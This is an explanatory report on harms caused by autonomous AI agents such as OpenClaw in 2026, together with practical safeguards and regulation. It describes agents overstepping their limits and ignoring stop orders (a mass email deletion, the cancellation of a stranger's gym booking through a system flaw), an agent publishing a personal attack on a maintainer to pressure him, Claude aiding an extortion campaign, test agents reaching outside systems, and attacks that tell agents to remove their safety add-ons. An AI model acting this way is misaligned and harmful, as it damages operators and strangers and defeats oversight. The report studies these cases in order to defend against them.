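Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. On 23 February 2026 she wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had been deleting her e-mail and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. The post drew close to 10 million views, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

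After trying the same job for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, Yue told the agent to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message, as quoted by Willison, ended with "don't action until I tell you to." The agent could search the mailbox and move messages to the trash by running commands on the Mac, and that was apparently its only instruction to wait.

The screenshots that Willison describes show Yue trying to stop the agent for about three minutes. One of the agent's commands had the comment "nuclear option" and would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing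 a Bomb'*, Yue later told the agent that she could stop it only by killing all the processes on the machine.

According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction during compaction, when the harness replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, unlike the toy inbox. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that the instruction existed only in the chat. If it had been in MEMORY.md, the harness would have supplied it again after compaction. Yue's explanation is plausible because Zhong and colleagues found the same fault in 28 of their reports.

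It is also incomplete. Even without the order to wait, Yue's message was still a request for suggestions, but the agent was deleting mail. Tom's Hardware reports that it was already archiving old mail in her other accounts, so the summary may have merged the two jobs into one clean-up. Nobody has published the summary, so this is a guess. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* mentions another possible cause. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she did not yet know whether she had missed one.

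However, the agent later wrote that it remembered Yue's order, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This doesn't disprove that the order had been lost from its context, because Yue's question about what had happened mentioned the order and so put it back. The agent also wrote that it would not happen again and saved the rule to its memory, but the saved rule is still only an instruction.

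Her attempts to stop the agent failed for a separate reason. OpenClaw's harness treats certain messages as commands to end a run, whatever the model would have done next. PC Gamer quotes a reply to Yue pointing out that the single word "stop" would have worked. Her longer messages evidently didn't match the list of stop phrases, so they reached the model as ordinary text. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, accepted more stop phrases, according to the Openclaw Newsletter. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes all three orders she typed. The phrase still has to be the whole message, and stopping a program the agent has started in the background takes a separate command.

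Accounts of the damage vary. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted e-mails, IBTimes UK reports thousands, and a speaker whom Ahmed quotes said the agent deleted the entire inbox. The last account is probably exaggerated, since the agent had a list of messages to keep. The commands in the screenshots moved Gmail messages to the trash, where they remain for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. Yue could therefore probably have recovered them, though she doesn't seem to have said whether she did.

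All of this comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots. *Incident 1542* (2026), in the public AI Incident Database, records it as her report, with one press article attached. PC Gamer wondered whether it had happened, because most people would have tried a plain "stop" first. But a director of alignment has little to gain from inventing what she called a "rookie mistake", and her account fits what others have found about compaction.

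### Chris Boyd's messages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began trying out the AI agent OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. According to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), he first had it compile a news digest and e-mail it to him at 5:30 every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and also spammed random contacts.

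Boyd called OpenClaw "half-baked" and blamed the way its developers had built it. His settings could also have been at fault, and it is unclear what he wanted the agent to do in iMessage. MEXC's *OpenClaw AI agent goes rogue, spamming users after iMessage access granted*, a repost on a cryptocurrency exchange, adds that he shut the agent down and changed its code. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) carries Bloomberg's text, so it is not a second source, and every version depends on what Boyd told a reporter.

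Boyd was almost certain to notice the problem because he and his wife were receiving the messages. If the agent had written only to other people, he would not have known until one of them complained. Switching the agent off could prevent further messages but not undo the ones people had already read.

Yue and Boyd both gave an agent more access after an easier job had gone well. The easier jobs revealed little about the new risks, because sending a digest only to the operator doesn't test how an agent behaves with a whole address book, and a small inbox never triggered the compaction that Yue blamed. Some of the Reddit users whom Ma and colleagues studied extended their agents' access in the same way.

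### A place on a gym's waiting list

Unlike Yue and Boyd, the gym member who lost a place on a waiting list in Australia had not chosen to run an agent. ABC News reported the case on 10 August 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird*, an entry on the agent's operator, dates the event to 30 April and names the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to book his gym classes. The agent discovered that the booking system did not enforce its own limit on how far ahead members could book. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent then booked him into classes months beyond the limit. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* says only that it offered to do this.

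Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent found that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the waiting-list spot of the person at the top, which moved Andrew to third. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says he moved to first, which contradicts the agent's own message. Some reports also say the agent removed someone from the class itself, but the message mentions only the waiting list.

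Andrew had asked a question that a list of possibilities would have answered, but the agent tested one of them on a real person. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, called this "specification gaming", which means achieving an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. It also resembles what Anthropic calls "overreach".

The agent reported the removal promptly and, apparently, truthfully. Andrew understood the message and at once asked it to put the person back, but it answered that it could not and that the person would have to rejoin the list themselves. Because he learned of the removal only afterwards, he could only try to reverse it. Approving each change to the booking system beforehand would have given him a chance to prevent it. The other member, whom nobody has identified, had no such chance, and IBTimes UK found nothing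 to suggest that anyone explained to them why their place had disappeared.

Andrew then had the agent report the flaw to the software's maker. IBTimes UK writes that the system now has one fewer weakness, but the maker has not confirmed this. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, neither the maker nor Anthropic responded to requests for comment. Engadget also said the episode could be a marketing stunt, given Andrew's job. He had written a blog post about the episode but has since deleted it without saying why.

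The official notice, ASD (2026), cites the ABC report and mentions no investigation of its own, so the case still depends on Andrew and the messages he provided. The sequence is technically ordinary, because a system that doesn't check who sent a cancellation request will accept one from anyone.

### The post about a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, says it is downloaded about 130 million times a month, in a post copied by Longterm Wiki. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to the library. Willison (2026) noted that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account showed signs of running on OpenClaw. Shambaugh rejected the proposal.

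The account replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. The post, quoted by 404 Media, claimed that he had closed the request because he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had searched his earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. Days later the agent was still active on GitHub and nobody had claimed responsibility for it.

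The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help. He said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before the agent published it, and apologised to Shambaugh. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an agent that worked on a schedule, used models from several providers and had very little supervision. Shambaugh's fourth post reproduces the agent's SOUL.md, which included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down. The file may have made an attack more likely, although nothing in it orders one.

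The rejected code and the blog post were public, but outsiders cannot confirm that the agent decided to write the post by itself. Shambaugh called it autonomous before he had heard from the operator, and the operator had an obvious reason to deny ordering it. 404 Media wrote of an "alleged" agent and noted that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had come from people pretending to be agents. Ars Technica added some confusion with an article on the case, which it withdrew because the article contained quotations that an AI had made up.

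Either the operator told the truth and had set up the agent so that he would not see what it published, or he lied and was using it as cover to harass Shambaugh. Shambaugh would have read the same words in either case, so a person who harasses someone this way can easily blame the agent.

### The answers compared

Yue shut down her agent herself, and Boyd reportedly did the same. Andrew learned of the removal only after it was complete, and the person behind the matplotlib agent said he had not read the post before it appeared.

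| | Yue | Boyd | Gym | Matplotlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator asked for | Suggestions for tidying an inbox, with no action before approval | A news digest; purpose of the iMessage access unclear | A way to move up a waiting list | Code contributions without human help |
| Access | Gmail and commands on a Mac mini | E-mail, then iMessage | The gym's booking system | A GitHub account and a blog |
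| What went wrong | The agent trashed e-mails | It sent over 500 messages | It removed another member from the list | It published a personal attack |
| Who noticed | Yue, as it happened | Boyd and his wife, as recipients | Andrew, when the agent told him | Shambaugh, the target |
| What stopped it | Killing all processes on the Mac | Boyd reportedly shut it down | The removal was complete before Andrew knew | Nothing at first; the agent stayed active for days |
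| What was recoverable | Probably most e-mails, for 30 days | Nothing that people had read | Not the lost place | An apology, after many people had read the post |
| Evidence | Her posts and screenshots | His account to Bloomberg | His account and messages | Public posts; the operator's role is unverified |

### Two operators who wanted the harm

In a threat intelligence report of August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude did much of the technical work. It also helped decide which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom amounts, and wrote the ransom notes.

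The operation had worked as its operator intended. Anthropic discovered it, closed the accounts, built an automated filter for similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities. However, a banned customer may open another account or switch to a different provider. Anthropic also could not retrieve the stolen data, because the operator could have copied it.

In the other case, Amazon's security researchers reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking attacker had broken into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February and averaged about 16 devices a day. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the work and write the software. Amazon thought the amount of software would normally suggest a well-staffed team, but attributed the campaign to one person or a very small group.

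Amazon learned so much because the attacker had left plans, code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. Its researchers shared their findings so that others could look for the same intruder. Organisations could then secure their devices and change their passwords, but those steps wouldn't reveal what the attacker had already copied.

### How much the agents added

The relevant quantity is the difference between what these people did and what they would have done without AI:

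added harm = harm with the agent − harm the same person would have caused without it

Only the first term can be observed, and only imprecisely, because victims don't always report break-ins. Anthropic's comparison with a team of criminals is an estimate rather than a measurement, made by people who know how such crimes usually work.

One person could harm thousands of people before agents existed. A Finnish court convicted a single man of stealing the records of the psychotherapy provider Vastaamo and of trying to extort money from thousands of its patients in 2020. The number of victims in Anthropic's case, seventeen, therefore doesn't prove by itself that the agent was essential. The amount of separate work that one person got through does seem new, because each victim's data had to be read and each demand calculated individually. Older software could send thousands of identical threats,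 but it could not read a stranger's accounts and work out what they could afford.

Amazon's case is more informative about skill. The researchers rated the attacker's ability as fairly low. The attacker succeeded against poorly protected devices but mostly failed against better defences and moved on to easier targets. AI let the attacker target far more places but apparently didn't provide expert skill. Newer models may help more, so this result could soon be out of date. The AI also only loosely fits the term "agent", since Amazon mainly describes it planning and writing code for a person.

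A smaller case in Anthropic's report suggests a larger gain in skill. Someone in Britain used Claude to write ransomware, programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have produced working versions alone. If so, little of the harm from those programs would have happened without Claude, at least until the seller found help elsewhere. Claude's role was closer to ordinary programming assistance than to that of an agent running an operation.

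These examples are also a biased sample. Companies can describe only the operators they catch, and an operator who leaves a server open may be less careful than most. Anthropic and Amazon sell AI services, so they have reasons to present themselves as vigilant and their products as powerful. But a company is also somewhat reluctant to announce that criminals used its product to extort emergency services, which makes the basic facts more believable.

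### When the supervisor is the source of harm

Better supervision would have helped in the accidents. Yue wanted to stop her agent and needed a command that worked. Andrew would presumably have refused to remove a stranger if the agent had asked him first.

Permission prompts, logs and stop commands would not have protected the extortionist's victims, because all three rely on the operator, and here the operator was the extortionist. This operator would have approved the prompts, and a log would have shown the stolen files to the person stealing them. Even a reliable stop command would not have helped the victims if only the extortionist could send it.

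Tools for supervision can make deliberate harm more efficient. A criminal also wants an agent that follows the plan, reports its errors and asks before doing something that could ruin the operation. The checkpoints that Zhou and colleagues designed to save shoppers' time would presumably save an extortionist's time too. This does not justify rejecting such tools, because many more people want to protect their inbox than to extort money from a hospital. But evidence that people supervise their agents well would not show that the agents are safe for everyone else.

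If the operator is malicious, protection has to come from someone else. A developer can train the model to refuse, although Claude did a great deal of work for the extortionist despite such training. A provider can watch for suspicious use and close accounts. The intended victims can secure their own systems, which stopped Amazon's attacker in many places. Checking who was cancelling would also have made the Australian booking system safer, whatever the agent or its operator intended.

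The matplotlib case falls between an accident and an attack. An operator who doesn't check what his agent publishes can truthfully say he didn't intend a particular post, but he chose not to check, and Shambaugh had no control over that choice. Making an agent's actions easier to see protects other people only if the operator looks and cares what happens to them.

### Detection when the model runs at home

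Anthropic could close the extortionist's accounts because the model ran on Anthropic's computers. If the extortionist had used a local model, Anthropic would have had no prompts to examine and no account to close. The extortionist could also have retrained the downloaded weights so that the model refused less often.

Other kinds of detection would remain. Stolen data still has to leave the victim's network, an intruder still leaves traces there, and an extortionist has to contact the victim to get paid. Amazon's discovery depended on files on an open server, which it could have found whatever model had produced them. If the police seized the operator's computer, they might also find the agent's transcripts.

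A local model mainly removes the chance of early detection by someone other than the victim. The provider of a hosted model may notice suspicious requests while the operator is still preparing, and may see that one account is pursuing many targets. Each victim sees only the attack on itself, often after the theft, so break-ins at 17 organisations could appear unrelated.

For now, a criminal who switches to a local model gives up some capability. Epoch AI estimated that models running on one gaming card lag roughly 6 to 12 months behind the best models. If that lag also applied to this kind of work, a home computer in late 2026 could run a model about as capable as the one the extortionist used in 2025, though it would probably do somewhat worse on long jobs. Renting a server for a larger open model would narrow the difference, but it would leave a payment record, and the hosting company might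 notice the traffic.

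## Safeguards one operator can apply

A well-meaning operator has to protect their files, accounts and contacts from an agent that usually works unwatched. Permission prompts and logs help only if the operator pays attention at the right moment, and the experiments on supervisors give little reason to count on that. Other safeguards work even if the operator does nothing. A backup, for example, still contains a file that the agent deleted while the operator was asleep.

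### Machines, accounts and keys

An agent that runs on its own computer can't delete the files on its operator's laptop. A virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, gives similar protection and costs less, and the operator can reset it to an earlier state. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) recommends using either one, with a user account that lacks administrator rights. An intruder who takes over the agent can then reach only that account's files.

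Zheng and colleagues call this separation "an effective air gap", which overstates the isolation. An air-gapped computer has no network connection, and OpenClaw needs one to receive messages and reach a hosted model. A separate computer also doesn't protect a mailbox, because an agent with the right login can empty it from any machine.

Giving the agent its own accounts reduces that exposure. An agent that has only its own e-mail address and phone number can't read the operator's correspondence or write from the operator's address. By January 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) recommended a separate phone number and browser profile. If the operator is logged in to a shop or bank in the browser the agent uses, the agent can use those accounts too. However, keeping the agent out of the operator's inbox also prevents it from organizing that inbox.

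For such jobs, the operator can issue a narrow credential, a login or key that permits only certain actions, such as reading a calendar without changing it. Each service needs its own credential so that the operator can cancel one without disturbing the rest. Services don't always offer narrow enough permissions. For instance, one Gmail permission rules out permanent deletion but still lets a program send mail.

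An agent may also find a more powerful key elsewhere on the machine. Zheng and colleagues advise keeping keys out of chats and storing them in environment variables, which are settings that programs can read while they run, but an agent that can run commands may be able to read those too.

Giving agents separate tasks does not necessarily isolate them from each other. An operator might let one agent browse the web and another handle private mail, so that neither has everything an attacker needs to steal data. But according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an agent outside a sandbox can by default read the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway and send them messages. The operator can restrict this in the settings or, better, run two gateways under different user accounts.

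### Spending limits and stop switches

Zheng and colleagues recommend paying for the model with prepaid credit instead of a linked credit card, because the service stops when the balance reaches zero. This works only if automatic top-ups are off. Prepaid credit would have protected people whose badly configured heartbeats ran up a bill overnight.

A spending limit on model use does little to prevent other damage. A ten-step job with Opus 5.5 costs about 34 cents with prompt caching, so $20 pays for 58 jobs, any one of which could empty a mailbox. The limit also doesn't cap the agent's purchases, but a payment card with a small balance would. When the credit runs out, the agent stops even if it is mid-task, perhaps halfway through moving a folder.

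A stop phrase, like the ones Summer Yue tried, goes through the agent's own harness, so it works only if the gateway receives and recognises it. Even if the gateway has frozen or an intruder controls it, the operator can stop the agent by shutting down the virtual machine, unplugging the computer, or cancelling the agent's credentials on the relevant service's website.

Cancelling credentials is often the best choice, since the operator can do it from a phone and it ends the agent's access to the mailbox even if the program keeps running. Switching off the computer is less final, because scheduled jobs may resume at the next start. Either way, somebody has to notice the problem first, so a stop switch depends on attention far more than a backup does.

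### Backups and delays

A backup lets the operator undo a deletion or a bad edit, provided the agent can't access it and the operator keeps several dated versions. A folder that only mirrors another will copy the deletion too. Programmers often rely on Git, which records successive versions of a project. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git keeps this history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Git also doesn't record files outside the project or files the user has set it to ignore.

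OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* release (2026) introduced full backups. A backup of the installation could help an operator restore memory files after tampering, but mail stored at Google needs a separate backup.

A delay gives the operator time to cancel or reverse an action. A trash folder postpones permanent deletion, and a mail program can hold each outgoing message for an hour. But if the operator doesn't check the held message, it still goes out. Requiring approval before sending is safer, because an unreviewed message stays a draft.

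### A file system that keeps the originals

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that applies the same principle to an agent's work on files:

- The agent's changes go into a separate store. The agent sees the changed files, but the originals stay intact until the user accepts the changes, which the agent can't do itself.
- After each command, YoloFS saves the state of the files and shows the agent what changed. The agent can then return to an earlier state.
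- By default, YoloFS asks the user before a program opens anything in their home folder. If no answer comes in time, it refuses.

They tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, one supposed formatter deleted documentation. In three tasks, the harmful command was a compiled program that the agent couldn't read directly. Nobody told the agent to look for damage.

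Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it mistook the damage for part of the job. For example, one script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent considered this normal. The original files were still intact because nobody had accepted the changes.

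The experiment didn't test whether a user would have rejected those three sets of changes. A deleted source folder should stand out in a list, but a user in a hurry may accept the whole list out of habit. YoloFS therefore still relies on the user to review the changes carefully at the end of a job, though the user loses nothing while away.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file.

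| | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS halved the interruptions, mostly by never prompting about files inside the project. It didn't make the agent better at routine work, since the difference between 98% and 99% is a single task. A program answered all the prompts and always chose "allow", so the test doesn't show whether people make better decisions with YoloFS.

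The same researchers designed the file system, wrote the tasks and ran the tests. Eleven tasks are too few for a precise success rate, and their projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made damage easier to spot. YoloFS runs only on Linux, and its developers connected it to three programming agents but not to OpenClaw.

### What no undo can reach

An operator can undo a change if they have kept the earlier version and control the place where the change happened. That doesn't help with a leaked password, because the thief has a copy on another computer. Changing the password makes that copy useless, but doesn't reverse what the thief has already done with it. A leaked medical record can't be replaced as a password can. The operator can send a correction to a message, but the recipient has already read the first version.

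Safeguards against leaks and unwanted messages therefore have to work before the agent acts. YoloFS can block a program from reading a secret file, but it doesn't control what the agent sends over the network. The simplest protection is to keep passwords and private documents off the agent's machine.

### When isolation blocks the work

A strict sandbox also interferes with legitimate work. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox didn't suit the job, for example because it blocked a project's tests or the graphics card. The harness then typically offers to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and after enough offers users switch the sandbox off.

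Codex first tries commands inside its sandbox and asks to leave the sandbox if they fail. It did this in all 11 tasks with hidden damage, but its prompts showed only the command, not its effect on the files, so a user who wanted the job done had good reason to agree.

According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the standard version of its optional sandbox has no network connection and can't change system files. Without a connection, a program inside can't send data out, but it also can't download anything it needs. If the operator turns the connection on, stolen data can get out again. Even with the connection off, the sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it that the agent has permission to change.

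Isolation is probably easiest to maintain when the agent has one fixed job. An inbox assistant needs the same few connections every day, so the operator can allow those and block the rest. A general assistant needs access to something new each week, and the operator may be tempted to loosen the settings permanently instead of making another exception.

### OpenClaw's settings since January

OpenClaw's developers have made it harder for strangers to reach an agent, while giving the agent itself more freedom on the operator's machine.

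| | Early 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the gateway | Programs on the same machine could connect without a code unless one had been set; the set-up program created one | Local connections only, unless authentication works; container images are an exception |
| Messages from unknown senders | Ignored until the operator approved a code | The same on most channels |
| Commands that need approval when nobody can answer | Refused | Commands run without approval |
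| Installing add-ons | Few checks | Installation stops if a scan fails or finds dangerous code, unless the operator overrides it |

The change to command approval matters most for an unattended agent. On 20 January, OpenClaw still refused a command by default if it needed approval and nobody was there to give it. By April, OpenClaw described running without approval as "now the default host behavior". The comparison isn't exact, because the January rule applied to sandboxed agents trying to run a command on the host computer. But an agent that would once have stopped for approval may now run the command without it.

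A November edition of OpenClaw's *Security* calls the defaults "conservative" and says operators who keep them are "in good shape". This is fair for contact with strangers but much less convincing for the agent's own actions, since the sandbox is off and commands need no approval. An agent with the messaging tool can also write to other conversations and on other services by default, which is a poor setting for anyone worried about repeating Chris Boyd's experience with iMessage.

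Operators have better tools for changing these settings than they had in January, though the tools help only those who check. One command now reports risky settings, and another shows where the agent's commands will run. OpenClaw also lists the standing permissions of scheduled jobs, and an operator who cancels a permission will see a new prompt the next time the job runs.

### Automated review, add-ons and advice

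Automated review isn't subject to fatigue, and in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, it stopped far more of the commands than people did. It still missed some, and any such check can also block harmless work. OpenClaw offers automated review as an option, with a person as the fallback.

Independent developers have written safety add-ons for OpenClaw. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a package that adds safety rules to the agent's instructions, checks its settings and uses a second agent to watch the first. The researchers tested it with GLM-5 as the model on 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories. It stopped 123 of them, with a rate of 85% to 90% in each category. Seven other add-ons each covered at most three categories, in which they stopped 45% to 70% of attacks.

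Liu and colleagues developed ClawKeeper and put together the attacks used to test it, so an outside test might give a lower figure. Their comparison doesn't include OpenClaw without any add-on, so it's unclear how many attacks GLM-5 would have resisted anyway. Because all 140 cases were attacks, the success rates don't show how often ClawKeeper would interrupt ordinary work.

They also warn that an attacker can tell an agent to remove a safety add-on installed inside it. The second agent avoids this weakness because it runs separately, but on the same machine it uses about as much computing power as another OpenClaw. When it detects possible danger, it asks the user to confirm, so this safeguard still depends on the user's attention.

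The seven-step guide by Zheng and colleagues is for people without technical training. It includes a skill that applies many of the settings automatically. They report no test of the guide or the skill, and leave it to future work to study whether people follow the advice and whether it protects them.

Most of the guide's advice is sensible, but only some of it works unattended. A limited user account and prepaid credit keep working after the operator has forgotten about them. Other steps require judgement every time, such as rejecting suspicious actions after the agent has read a web page. The guide also recommends scanning new skills automatically, but a clean result from one scanner is weak reassurance. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of 67,453 skill submissions in which more than 80% of the skills flagged by at least one of three scanners were flagged by only one.

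### The inbox agent, set up for an unattended mistake

Suppose the operator wants the agent to archive old newsletters every morning at seven, delete obvious junk and list the e-mails that need an answer. The following arrangement would make a mistaken mass deletion recoverable even if nobody is watching:

1. The agent runs in a virtual machine that contains no personal files, saved passwords or logged-in browser.
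2. A small ordinary program, with no language model in it, holds the login to the mailbox. It runs on another machine, where the agent can't change it or read the login. The agent can ask it to list, read or archive a message, or to move one to a holding folder. It can't ask it to send or delete anything.
3. The mail program moves at most 100 messages a day to the holding folder. After 30 days there, it puts them in Gmail's trash, where they stay for another 30.
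4. Every morning at six, a backup program copies the mailbox to a drive that the agent can't reach. It keeps each dated copy for 90 days.
5. The virtual machine can connect only to the model provider, the mail program and the operator's chat service. OpenClaw's settings restrict the agent's messages to the operator's own conversation.
6. The model runs on $20 of prepaid credit, without automatic top-ups. To stop the agent, the operator cancels the mail program's access in their Google account, from a phone if necessary.

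Suppose that one Monday, while the operator is on holiday, the agent mistakes 4,000 old e-mails for junk. The mail program's daily limit allows it to move only 100 of them to the holding folder. If the agent tries again every day, the folder will contain 2,100 messages after three weeks, and the operator can move them all back. Even without the limit, Gmail would erase nothing for 60 days, and the backup copy from that Monday morning would last for 90 days.

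This costs little money but a good deal of effort, and an operator who can't program would need help with the second and third steps. Several things can still go wrong:

- The agent can read private mail, and so can the model provider. A hostile e-mail might also persuade the agent to repeat something private in its summary, which then passes through the chat service.
- Reading mail includes reading password-reset messages, which can open other accounts. The network limits make these hard for the agent to use, and the mail program could withhold messages from banks and similar senders, but a filter will miss some.
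- The agent may leave an urgent e-mail off its list. Nothing disappears from the mailbox, so no backup helps, and the operator may miss a deadline.
- One wrongly discarded e-mail a week attracts less attention than 4,000 at once. If the operator first looks for it after six months, every copy may be gone.
- A backup that nobody has ever tried to restore may turn out to be incomplete, and a thief who steals the drive gets the whole mailbox unless it is encrypted.
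- After a few quiet months, the operator may decide to let the agent send replies. The backups will continue to work, but they can't bring back a message once someone has read it.
- The mail program may contain a mistake of its own. The operator probably wrote it with an agent's help, and nobody else has checked it.

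## Safety review and legal responsibility when there is no institution

In a company, someone other than the author would normally check that mail program before it was used on a customer's mailbox. Large AI developers test a model before releasing it, decide in advance which results would call for extra protection or a delay, and bring in outside testers. They may offer a risky model to a few customers first. They also have staff who respond to incidents and managers who can cancel a release.

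A solo builder who uses a hosted model gets some of this review along with the model:

| Part of the review | What a hosted model brings | What the agent still lacks | What changes with a local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | The provider has tested the model | Tests with this harness, these skills and these accounts | Any tests covered the original weights, not a quantised or retrained copy |
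| Stated thresholds | The provider's limits for the model | A limit at which the operator must switch the agent off | Nobody can enforce a limit after publication |
| Outside testers | Some providers hire them | Anyone independent who looks at the agent | At most, earlier tests of the original weights |
| Staged access | The provider can withhold its riskiest models | A gradual start; the agent may get mail, files and money on the first day | Everyone can download the weights at once |
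| Incident response | The provider can change filters or close the account | Somebody to whom an injured stranger can report | Only the operator can respond |
| Power to cancel | The provider can withdraw the model | Anyone who can overrule the operator | Only the operator can stop the agent |

The provider reviews the model but not the rest of the agent, which also affects the risk of harm. Tests of OpenClaw and its variants found that the same model can be much riskier in one harness than in another.

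An operator can fill some of the gaps alone. They can give the agent read-only access for the first month, or commit in writing to end the trial if the agent misfiles two bills. But the operator who set that limit also decides whether a missing bill counts toward it.

### Does review work?

In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised scope in internal tests. That fault would matter in any agent with access to real accounts. This is only one case, and nobody can know what the model would have done after release. Epoch AI was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so the decision may not have set OpenAI back very much.

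Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached outside systems, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts about 30 incidents that four laboratories have disclosed, roughly half of which affected outsiders. Parnes is an executive at a security vendor. The count doesn't show how many tests ended without trouble or how many faults testing caught.

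These incidents are a better reason to isolate tests properly than to skip them. A model that breaks out of a test might have done the same later while working for a customer, with fewer people watching. The public knows about the incidents because the laboratories recorded and disclosed them, which a hobbyist might never do. To find out how much review helps, researchers would need to compare the harm from reviewed and unreviewed agents doing similar work, and nobody has those figures.

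The US government responded on 16 October, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use that term for AI.

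A careful hobbyist could adopt many of the practices listed in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, such as narrow access, single-use machines, a short list of permitted network connections and a quick way to stop the agent. The agencies also advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, which is sensible at home too. Other items make no sense for one person. Independent audits require an organization to audit, and a rule that work resumes only when the leadership is satisfied adds nothing if the builder is also the leadership.

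The agencies' definition of a control incident also fits an inbox assistant poorly. It covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. If a hidden sentence in a newsletter makes an agent leak private mail, the leak doesn't count because an attacker directed it, though that distinction hardly matters to the person whose mail leaked.

### Personal use and free software in EU law

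The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, assigns most duties to two roles. A "provider" develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, so the term covers more than companies that serve models. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. Article 2(10) exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". Someone whose agent sorts their private mail therefore has no deployer's duties, but a freelancer whose agent answers clients can't use this exemption.

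The exemption doesn't mention providers. A person who builds an agent at home might formally count as one, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. This would usually have little effect, because the heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and an inbox assistant is not one of them.

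Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with three exceptions: high-risk systems, prohibited practices, and systems covered by the transparency rules in Article 50. One of those rules requires providers to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI. An agent that writes to strangers without disclosing that it is an AI could therefore fall under the Act even if all its code is open source. A regulator seems unlikely to pursue a hobbyist over this, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

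Other laws still apply to personal use. EU data protection law has its own exemption for purely personal activity, but the European Court of Justice decided in *Lindqvist* (2003) that the exemption does not cover publishing personal details on a public web page. An operator whose agent publishes a post about a named person could therefore have legal duties that an operator whose agent only sorts their email does not.

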